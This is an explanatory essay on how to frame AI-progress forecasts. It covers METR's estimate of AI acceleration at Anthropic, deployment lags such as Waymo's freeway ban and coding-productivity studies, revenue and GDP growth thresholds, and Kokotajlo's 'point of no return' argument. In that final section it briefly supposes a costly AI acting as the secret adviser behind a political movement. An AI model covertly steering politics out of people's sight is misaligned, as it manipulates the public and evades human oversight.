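METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had contributed in late 2025. Counting only 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up from AI of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. In Cotra's terms, taking AI away from Anthropic would slow its progress by about 41% (1 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 0.59). Parity would require AI working alone to maintain more than 59% of the current pace. That seems unlikely so far, because METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts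 of model training without human help.

Outsiders cannot check the 80%, the most important number, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it said that publishing this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. If AI's share were 40% instead, its speed-up would be about 1.4 rather than 1.7. METR's judgment is more credible because it took no payment from Anthropic and openly described what it had to leave out.

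### What a doubling implies about researchers

A company whose AI progress doubles must have sped up its researchers by much more than a factor of two, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Her argument has three steps:

1. AI improves through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. For example, if each used to contribute half, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
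2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of labor. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labor.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to add more and more labor just to maintain the new pace. After several months, the required uplift might be about ten.

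Cotra stresses that the answer could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, but METR distrusts self-reports of this kind.

An uplift of ten is hard to reconcile with the August calculation. Starting from 2 and doubling every five months, Kokotajlo's coding uplift would have reached only about 2.5 by November. The uplift for research as a whole should be lower than for coding, since AI helps less with some other parts of the job. Either Kokotajlo's starting point was much too low, or METR's estimate or Cotra's assumptions are too high.

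Bottlenecks are one reason to doubt the higher uplift estimates. METR's Thomas Kwa tried to infer researchers' uplift from Anthropic's reported code output. A commenter on his post considered a researcher who spends half their time on work other than coding. If the research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding can at most double the researcher's output. A tenfold uplift would therefore require AI to speed up nearly everything researchers do, including reading, planning and interpreting results.

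### The move to 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published their forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

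The change is easy to miss because the headline milestone also changed. Kokotajlo's August median for the *Automated Coder* was November 2027. The November forecast is also for 2027, but for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a much harder milestone.

The authors used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive:

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
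| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulated futures in the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The February date deserves the least confidence. METR's result was very unlikely under the model, so the simulations that match it rely on unusual combinations of assumptions. The model may also be wrong, and the authors had several ideas about why but reached no strong conclusions. The other estimates draw heavily on data from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look. Still, even the latest date among them is earlier than Kokotajlo's previous median, and he had expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group.

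### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a related target in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage risks from its AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the policy's threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings the improvement that previously took two. Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" this doubling, and AI must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of it.

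In August, Anthropic stated publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of its report was less definite. The central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

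On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, states that the model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's overall progress.

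Counting expectations makes good sense for safety because benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for the scores may take precautions too late. Anthropic acknowledged on November 2 that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. But in the filing, Anthropic does not specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

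A forecasting question about when Anthropic would declare the threshold met would have resolved on November 10, 2026. A question about when AI actually doubles the company's pace of progress would be much harder to resolve, because METR's confidence interval for the acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and covers all causes, not just AI.

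## The gap between what AI can do and what it is used for

AI companies may automate much of their own research while most banks, hospitals and law firms still work roughly as they do now. The deployment lag is the time between AI becoming able to do some work and people using it for that work. Estimates range from a year or two to several decades.

### Causes of delay

An AI that can prepare an ordinary tax return may at first cost more than an accountant, delaying its use. This delay tends to end as computing gets cheaper, unless the price also has to cover a person who checks the work.

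Checking an unreliable AI's work can take as much time as the AI saves. Suppose an accountant takes four hours to prepare a tax return. If checking the AI's draft takes one hour, and the accountant has to redo one draft in ten from scratch, the average return takes 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 hours. If checking takes three hours and one draft in four has to be redone, the average is 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 4 hours, and the firm saves no time. Programmers already have this problem. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study of 6,000 sessions with coding agents in which only 44% of the agents' code ended up in the users' saved work.

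The law may also allow only a licensed preparer to sign a tax return. Liability is a separate obstacle, because an accountant who might have to pay the fine for a mistake will want to check every return, even where no law requires it.

Firms usually have to reorganize before they get much out of a new technology. Many early electric factories replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came decades later, when factories put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the floor. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 on American manufacturers that used AI. Productivity and profits fell at first and improved later, and older businesses suffered most of the early losses.

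Some work may stay with people because customers want a person, as many would for a funeral or a divorce. Better AI doesn't necessarily remove this preference, so AI may never meet a target that requires it to do *all* of some kind of work. Use can also lag behind ability because building enough chips, power stations and robots takes time.

### How the wording assigns the delay

A question's verb largely determines which of these delays the forecast has to allow for.

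| Wording | Delays included | Delays left out |
|---|---|---|
| AI "can" prepare tax returns | Reliability, if the question sets an error rate | Cost, regulation, liability, reorganization, customers who want a person |
| An AI tax preparer "is commercially available" | Also the developer's decision to release it, any permission needed to sell it, and cost if there is a price limit | Reorganization, buyers' worries about liability, customers who want a person |
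| AI "is used for" half of all tax returns | All of them | None |

"Commercially available" is vague, because a product sold in only one American state could count. It also excludes models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. LEAP's AGI definition requires a commercial system and sets a cost limit, so the date it gives for AGI includes the wait for a release and part of the wait for lower prices, but not the years employers might need to adopt the system.

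A forecast about what AI is used for should specify the share of cases in which AI must do the task, such as half, and whether a person may supervise it. For example, if AI drafts every tax return and an accountant spends ten minutes on each, AI counts as preparing all of the returns if supervision is allowed and none if it must work alone.

Tom Davidson's measure is a compromise between what AI can do and what it is used for. It counts a task only if organisations could profitably hand it to AI within a year, whether or not they choose to.

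### Two years or several decades

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for a long lag between what AI can do and its use. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing applications, and adopting them each have their own timescale. Benchmarks mostly track methods, so a sudden jump in scores is weak evidence of economic impact. They expect institutions and regulation to keep adoption decades behind capability where mistakes are dangerous.

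The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. This is a good objection, because a sufficiently capable AI could plan its own introduction, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to work out how to rearrange the factory around electric motors.

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates the "diffusion gap", which he defines as the time between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that *does* at least half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread after it became invaluable for most jobs, and he thinks AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. AI could shorten the gap further by doing the work of the IT department a company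 would otherwise have to hire. His main reason to expect a longer gap is regulation.

Alexander also estimates a "superhuman gap", which starts at the same moment and ends when AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. His median estimate is four years. He concludes that superhuman AI will probably arrive before human-range AI has finished spreading.

Comparing the two medians doesn't quite prove this, since the gaps could be correlated. But if they are independent and roughly log-normal, his percentiles imply about a 65% chance that superhuman AI comes first. The chance is probably higher, because he thinks superintelligence itself is one of the main things that could make AI spread quickly.

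The diffusion gap also starts when AI can do 90% of jobs but ends when it is doing only 50% of them. The gap would be longer if it ended when AI was doing 90%. It could also be negative, if AI were doing half of all knowledge work before it could do the hardest jobs in the 90%.

Forecasters who focus on AI research need only a much weaker assumption, that AI companies will adopt their own systems within a year or two. This is easier to defend because an AI company can use its own model before the public release, without finding customers or waiting for a licence. METR's estimate that AI has already accelerated progress at Anthropic fits this view, but it doesn't indicate how quickly a hospital will adopt AI.

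Programmers outside the AI companies have also been quick to adopt coding agents. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined 129,134 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and estimated that 16–23% had adopted these agents, which were only a few months old. The study looked for traces that agents leave, such as co-author credits, so it estimates how many projects had used an agent but not how much of the work agents did.

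### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of a deployment lag. In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. Google's project, now a separate company called Waymo, began driving selected members of the public around Phoenix in 2017, with an employee behind the wheel as a safety driver. It opened a service without safety drivers to the general public there in October 2020. Whether Brin's prediction came true on time or three years late depends on whether a ride with a safety driver counts.

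In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. He allowed for regulatory delay by expecting approval in only some places, but the forecast failed because the cars still needed a driver to supervise them.

By November 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That is a real business, but Americans take billions of car trips a week, so it is only about one trip in ten thousand. A forecast threshold of 1% of trips would still be unmet, 14 years after Brin's prediction.

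Progress can also go backwards. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another car, on Highway 280, tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said the incidents near the construction site caused no injuries or collisions. The restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

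The regulator was reacting to an unusual situation that the cars kept getting wrong, not to Waymo's average safety record. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to the company's own analysis, which Fortune reported. Waymo would easily meet a capability target based on average crash rates, even while California considers the same cars too dangerous for its freeways.

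California's order applies only in that state, but Waymo paused its freeway service in other states too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had the service: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Phoenix, Miami and Austin lost it because of the company's own caution, which a forecaster who looked only at each state's regulations would have missed. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was the second freeway halt of the year.

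These facts would settle three reasonable-looking questions in three different ways:

| Question, as of November 18, 2026 | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Has Waymo carried passengers on a freeway with nobody at the wheel? | Yes | It did so until November, and the ban doesn't change that |
| Can a member of the public take a driverless Waymo on a freeway? | No | California forbids it, and Waymo has paused the service elsewhere |
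| Does Waymo operate in at least 15 American cities? | Ambiguous | Paoletto gives 15 cities, but Aguilar Prieto gives 13 operating areas |

The two counts probably differ because they group neighbouring cities differently, and naming a source would have settled which one to use. A less obvious problem with the freeway questions is that the answer to "has Waymo carried passengers?" stays Yes after the first ride, while the answer to "can a member of the public take a ride?" may change several times a year. A question about when driverless cars "arrive" should therefore specify whether a service has to last, for example by requiring twelve months without a halt.

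Even the question "Is Waymo allowed to operate?" needs careful definition, because the answer can depend on the type of road. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the state restricted both Waymo's permit for carrying the public and its permit for driverless testing, so it can do neither on freeways. The state did not withdraw the permits, and the cars were still working on city streets.

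### More code, but not more finished software

Programmers need no licence and can try an AI agent in an afternoon, so software should be one of the easiest places for AI to have an effect. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tested this with records covering about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It compared firms that adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all, assuming that all of them would otherwise have followed similar trends.

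After firms adopted coding agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more "pull requests", which are batches of changes that a colleague reviews before they become part of the product. But the number of completed tasks and features did not rise significantly, and the tasks did not get bigger. Employment didn't change measurably. Finished work may have increased slightly, but the estimates rule out an increase above 12%.

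Reviewing the extra code took up much of the time that agents saved. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's account of the study. The time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49%, and the share of submissions that reviewers sent back for revision nearly doubled. By March 2026, 80% of the firms used AI for some code review, but AI wrote only 23% of the review comments.

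Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found larger gains, but these also shrank at each stage. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools, which together raised commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. More new apps appeared on four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not increase.

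To explain this, Demirer and colleagues model each stage of production as a combination of AI's output and human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. If code and human review matter equally, and both start at 1, this gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while leaving review unchanged raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because people can't review it fast enough. This example assumes equal weights for code and review for illustration, but other weights would also produce a limit.

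A question about whether AI will double programmers' output could therefore resolve Yes if output is measured in commits and No if it is measured in releases. The limit lasts only as long as people do the reviewing. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers expect better AI to ease these bottlenecks. Both studies also average over several years of tools, many much weaker than the agents available by late 2026. They are good evidence that coding speed is a poor measure of software output, but weaker evidence about how long the gap will last.

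METR's report on Anthropic doesn't necessarily contradict these findings, because it measured a different outcome, at one AI company, several months later. Anthropic may also be unusually good at reorganizing its work around AI, and it has a strong incentive to be.

### Revenue as a measure of deployment

Revenue avoids many of these problems because it covers every industry at once, and customers rarely keep paying for something they don't use. The AI Futures Project uses revenue as one of its anchors for forecasting automated coding. But revenue depends on prices as well as use. If a company halves its prices and its customers use 80% more, revenue falls by 10% (0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9) even though deployment has grown.

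The same sales can also produce different revenue figures. In September 2026, news organisations widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) was $70 billion. In October the figure became $50 billion, although OpenAI had lost no customers. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the difference came from sales through partners such as cloud providers.

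Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 in revenue and $20 as an expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI would record only the $80 it receives. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, and both leave $80 after the provider's cut. The $70 billion figure was meant to show investors what OpenAI's revenue would be under Anthropic's method.

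A question about whether OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $60 billion in September 2026 would therefore have resolved Yes on the figures published that month and No on those published in October. With a $50 billion threshold, the answer would depend on rounding, because Mills gives the revised figure as $50 billion, while KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, citing a Reuters source, gives it as "almost $50 billion".

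The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI's actual revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter, which is a rate of about $40 billion a year. This is compatible with the $50 billion figure, because a fast-growing company takes in more in the last month of a quarter than in the average month. A question writer who uses revenue to measure deployment should specify the period and how to count partner sales, and should preferably wait for audited accounts.

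These figures are all small compared with the world's wages. Workers earn roughly $50 trillion a year, so $50 billion in revenue is about 0.1% of wages. If AI did its work at a tenth of what people would charge, the same revenue would pay for work worth about 1% of wages. Revenue alone can't distinguish between these cases, because it measures what customers paid and not what the work would have cost without AI.

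## Growth in world economic output

World economic output is a broader target than AI revenue because it includes gains that don't go to AI companies. If a farm pays $200 a year for an AI service that adds $20,000 to its harvest, the AI company's revenue rises by $200, but world output rises by about $20,000. Output normally grows by around 3% a year, so it doubles roughly every 23 years. Forecasters who use it as a target ask whether and when AI will make it grow several times faster.

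### Growth thresholds on one scale

Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, interviewed Ajeya Cotra about her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which counts AI as transformative if it makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that output doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. The definition doesn't specify what form the AI takes. Cotra saw this as an advantage because people can use the definition without first settling whether AI has to be a single program or have feelings, but she admitted that this also makes the target less concrete.

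The full definition, quoted in Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, requires the software to cause the acceleration on the assumption that people use it wherever that would be profitable. This makes it closer to a capability target, because a worldwide ban on AI could keep growth at 3% without changing Cotra's date. Her model estimates when somebody could afford the computing power to train a single system with that much potential, and doesn't forecast growth. She thought the true date could be earlier if several specialised systems could cause the acceleration together, or later if developers lacked the right training data.

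Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses world output to describe how suddenly AI will change the world, a change usually called "takeoff". In a definition quoted by AI Impacts, he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. The four years have to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because output that doubles in one year also doubles over any four-year interval containing that year, unless there is a slump. Christiano's slow takeoff can be much faster than that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called a takeoff slow only if it took decades or centuries.

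Other forecasts set the threshold as a percentage of the previous peak. The Metaculus question uses 130%, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, used 115%. All these thresholds can be compared by doubling time, since output growing at a steady rate *g* doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Target | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
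| Recent world growth | 3% | 23 years |
| Tournament, 115% of the previous peak | 15% | 5 years |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Metaculus, 130% of the previous peak | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Cotra's tenfold acceleration | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Christiano's one-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |

Cotra's 32% comes from dividing the doubling time by ten, from 25 years to 2.5. Multiplying the growth rate by ten instead gives 28%, because output that doubles in 25 years grows by 2.8% a year.

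Economic growth can meet one threshold in the table without meeting another that looks similar. An economy that grew by 30% in one year and 3% in each of the next three would meet the Metaculus target, but it would be only 42% larger after four years, not double. One that grew by 19% every year would double in four years without ever reaching 30% annual growth.

The percentage targets are measured from the previous peak so that a rebound from a slump does not count, but Christiano's definition does not exclude rebounds. If a war halved world output and rebuilding restored it over the next four years, output would have doubled in that time without exceeding its prewar level.

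Measuring from the previous peak can also delay recognition of a real boom. If a pandemic cut world output from 100 to 80 and AI then made it grow by 35% a year, output would reach 108 after one year. That is only 8% above the old peak, so a question that requires output to reach 130% of its previous peak would resolve a year late.

### Gradual AI progress and sudden growth

AI could improve gradually and still fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI might have little effect on total output until it is almost powerful enough to dominate it.

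A reply to that post works out when this would happen. It assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1 unit, the total first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 unit to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was 1/81 of a unit and the total was about 1.01. The total therefore almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output would make it a full doubling, so the takeoff would narrowly count as slow.

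If AI output grew fivefold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would start when AI output was a third of human output. Over that year, the total would go from 1⅓ to 2⅔ times human output. In the previous four years, it would have grown by only about a third, plus any growth in human output, so the takeoff would be fast. In this model, the answer to Christiano's question depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three each year.

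The model also shows why ordinary growth today is weak evidence about growth over the next decade. If AI output were 0.1% of human output and tripled every year, it would add only 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year but would match human output in a little over six years.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. Some of the experts worked on AI, and others on risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. One question was whether world GDP in any year by 2100 would exceed 115% of its highest level in any earlier year. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares the answers with those from a follow-up survey that included the same question. Respondents to the survey also estimated the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as the same 15% jump in GDP.

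| Median forecast (number of people) | Tournament: 15% jump by 2100 | Follow-up: 15% jump by 2100 | Follow-up: "transformative AI" by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34) | 3% (78) | 3.8% (78) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) | 16% (58) |
| AI experts only | 25% (5) | 5% (23) | 15% (23) |

Only five AI experts answered, so their median of 25% is one person's forecast and is weak evidence that they disagree deeply with superforecasters, whose median was 2.75%. When 23 experts answered the follow-up, their median was 5%, not far from the superforecasters' 3%. The follow-up also has weaknesses, because its forecasters had no incentive to be accurate and did not discuss their answers.

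The last two columns are inconsistent. A jump that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the chance for 2100 must be at least as high. Yet the AI experts gave 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100. They seem to have thought about AI when asked about "transformative AI" and about economic history when asked about GDP. Wording similarly led to different dates for "every task" and "every occupation" in the AI Impacts survey.

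Superforecasters gave fast growth a low chance even though they thought AGI was likely. Their median forecasts were 74.8% that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, and 2.75% for a 15% jump. If such a jump required AGI, these medians would imply that AGI leads to one less than 4% of the time. The AI experts' tournament forecasts, 87% for AGI and 25% for the jump, imply about 29%. Dividing one group median by another is crude, but most superforecasters must have expected AGI with fairly ordinary growth.

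The superforecasters' predictions deserve less weight than their track record might suggest. As Hadshar notes, they earned that record mainly on short-range political and economic questions, and there is little evidence that it carries over to technical subjects or unprecedented events. The tournament forecasts also date from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Metaculus forecasts

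Metaculus forecasters consider explosive growth much more likely. The table includes Kiely (2020), *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, and Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet*. Caplan, an economist, has bet that world output will not reach 130% of its previous peak in any year before 2043.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will world output first exceed 130% of its previous peak? | January 2055 (median) | 114 | October 2025 |
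| Will output double in four years before 2050? | 43% | 92 | October 2025 |
| Will a four-year doubling come before a one-year doubling? | 57% | 222 | October 2025 |
| Will an eight-year doubling come before a two-year doubling? | 61% | 45 | October 2025 |

| Will Caplan lose his bet? | 15% | 37 | December 2024 |

The median for the 130% question moved from January 2055 to October 2059 in the four months after October 2025. No new forecasters joined during that time, so a few people revising their answers can probably shift the median by years.

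Metaculus forecasters gave a 58% chance to a 30% jump after human-level AI, which is hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' implied 4% for a jump half that size. The two forecasts aren't fully comparable, because the tournament's growth question did not mention AI and the Metaculus window could run past 2100. Opinions on Metaculus also vary widely, with quartiles of 32% and 79% in January 2025, when the forecast was 60%. Even so, Metaculus users and superforecasters seem to disagree about how AI would affect an economy, not only about when it will arrive.

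### The 2026 survey of economists

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each person gave a forecast of American GDP growth and a second forecast that assumed rapid AI progress, meaning that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

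Without any assumption about AI, all the groups expected growth of 2.4–2.5% a year in the late 2020s. For the late 2040s, the group medians ran from 2.5% for economists to 3% for AI experts. Assuming rapid AI progress raised the forecasts for the late 2040s, but only moderately:

| Forecast for 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid | Median growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Doubling time at the median |
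|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 20 years |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 18 years |
| General public | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 16 years |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 13 years |

Growth of 3.5% a year would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5% would, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But the United States grew by slightly more than 4% a year from 1951 to 1973 without AI. Even the AI experts' 90th percentile is far below the lowest threshold that forecasters use for transformative growth.

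The comparison with those thresholds isn't exact, because the survey asked about five-year averages in one country. One year of 15% growth and four years of 3% average 5.3%, the same as the AI experts' median. Some experts also forecast growth well above 10%, which the median doesn't show.

Two people can disagree about growth because one expects rapid AI progress and the other doesn't, or because they expect different effects from the same progress. In the survey, most of the disagreement about long-run growth came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that disagreement about the pace of AI progress was more important.

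Economic research shows the same split. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, Daron Acemoglu estimated that realistic near-term adoption of AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most of the exposed tasks are of low value or still hard to automate reliably. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor. Their case depends on a feedback loop in which extra output is invested in machines that can do the work of people, and those machines produce still more output. Today, countries can use extra output to build more machines but not to create more workers. AI researchers may also find better ways to use the machines. The loop weakens if some essential task still needs people or if machines take a long time to build.

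Economists in the survey gave several reasons to expect less growth: no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth, the population is ageing, and many people might stop working in a rapid scenario. The lack of precedent is a weak objection to a scenario in which AI can do most work, since no earlier technology could. The obstacles to building power plants and robot factories are a stronger objection.

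The survey's economists may also be unrepresentative. Only 147 of the 4,866 economists and AI experts invited (3%) finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers for experience and location made little difference, but it can't correct for any unusual interest in AI among respondents. Only two of the 69 economists who finished came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, that the researchers had hoped to include.

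### What real GDP counts

All these questions use real GDP, but output can also grow enormously without much effect on it. Statisticians combine different goods and services, such as translations and hours of nursing care, by multiplying each quantity by a price and adding the results. AI changes prices as well as quantities, so the total depends on which year's prices they use.

A hypothetical economy produces only translations and care. At first it produces 1,000 translations at $10 each and 9,900 hours of care at $100 an hour, worth $1 million altogether. Then AI takes over translation. Every year for ten years, the number of translations doubles and their price halves. By the end, the economy produces 1,024,000 translations at about one cent each, and as much care as before.

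| Prices used | Output at the start | Output after ten years | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year's | $1,000,000 | $11,230,000 | 1,023% |
| Last year's | $990,010 | $1,000,000 | 1% |
| Updated every year | | | About 8% |

Rich countries generally update the weights every year, so their statistics would show growth of about 0.75% a year. Measured GDP would barely grow even though the output of translations, one of the economy's two products, rose a thousandfold, because people never spend more than 1% of their money on them.

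*What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* observes that transistors have become so cheap that, at recent prices, all the transistors in the world in 1960 were worth almost nothing. It concludes that real GDP mostly tracks goods whose production nobody has revolutionised, such as housing.

The low figure can still be right. Once a translation costs a cent, people translate menus and junk mail, so one more translation is worth very little to them, and they have no more nursing care than before. Real GDP is a fairly good measure of how much people value a small change in what they can buy. It is less reliable for large changes, because the first translations, such as a refugee's medical records, were worth far more than a cent.

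New goods make the problem worse. If a company invents a cancer cure and sells it for $1,000, GDP counts $1,000 per patient, even though many patients would have paid everything they had. New goods can also hold down measured growth later on. Suppose AI and robots do all the work, and output of every product that exists today doubles each year. People have more of those products than they want, so they spend 98% of their money on something new, whose output grows by only 1% a year. Measured growth is then 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 3%, which is close to today's rate even though the economy no longer depends on human workers.

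Free goods can make GDP fall. If a family replaces a $2,000-a-year human tutor with a free AI tutor that is just as good, measured output falls by $2,000 a year until the family spends the money on something else. Statisticians could avoid this by treating the switch as a fall in the price of tutoring, but they would have to judge whether the two tutors were equally good.

These problems come from the statistics themselves, so more careful resolution criteria can't fix them. Energy use is one possible check, because it can be measured without prices. Some people in the 2026 survey who forecast high growth doubted that GDP would remain meaningful. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they pointed out that nobody knows whether American GDP would include production in space.

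### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo made a different objection in December 2020, years before he co-wrote *AI 2027*. He argued that even a perfect measure of output could miss the date that matters most. His argument has five premises:

1. The date that matters for AI risk is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce that risk.
2. Nothing except AI is likely to speed up world growth in the next couple of decades, so faster growth will come some time *after* the AI capabilities that cause it.
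3. An AI-caused point of no return would also follow from certain AI capabilities, after a delay of its own.
4. The capabilities needed for the two events may be different, and so may the delays.
5. There are many plausible ways for the point of no return to come first.

He concludes that growth is a poor guide to the point of no return, which could easily come years before growth accelerates. For example, a single brilliant AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the secret adviser behind a political movement. To accelerate the world economy, AI has to be cheaper than workers in a large share of jobs, and companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best AI off the market.

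Whether the first premise holds depends on what the forecast is for. A finance ministry that wants to know when tax revenue will rise should forecast output, whatever happens to AI risk. Even for people who care mainly about risk, nobody can observe the day the point of no return happens, which is also a problem with Open Philanthropy's early definition of transformative AI. Kokotajlo replies that it is more important for a target to capture what matters than to be precise. When asked for something measurable, he thought the stock-market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better proxy than world output.

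Critics have mostly attacked the fourth and fifth premises. They argue that there are far more ways for AI to be useful than to be catastrophic, so some acceleration should come before any disaster. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require AI to automate, say, 30% of human tasks, which could well include enough to cause a point of no return. This reply shows that the order is uncertain, but not which order is more likely.

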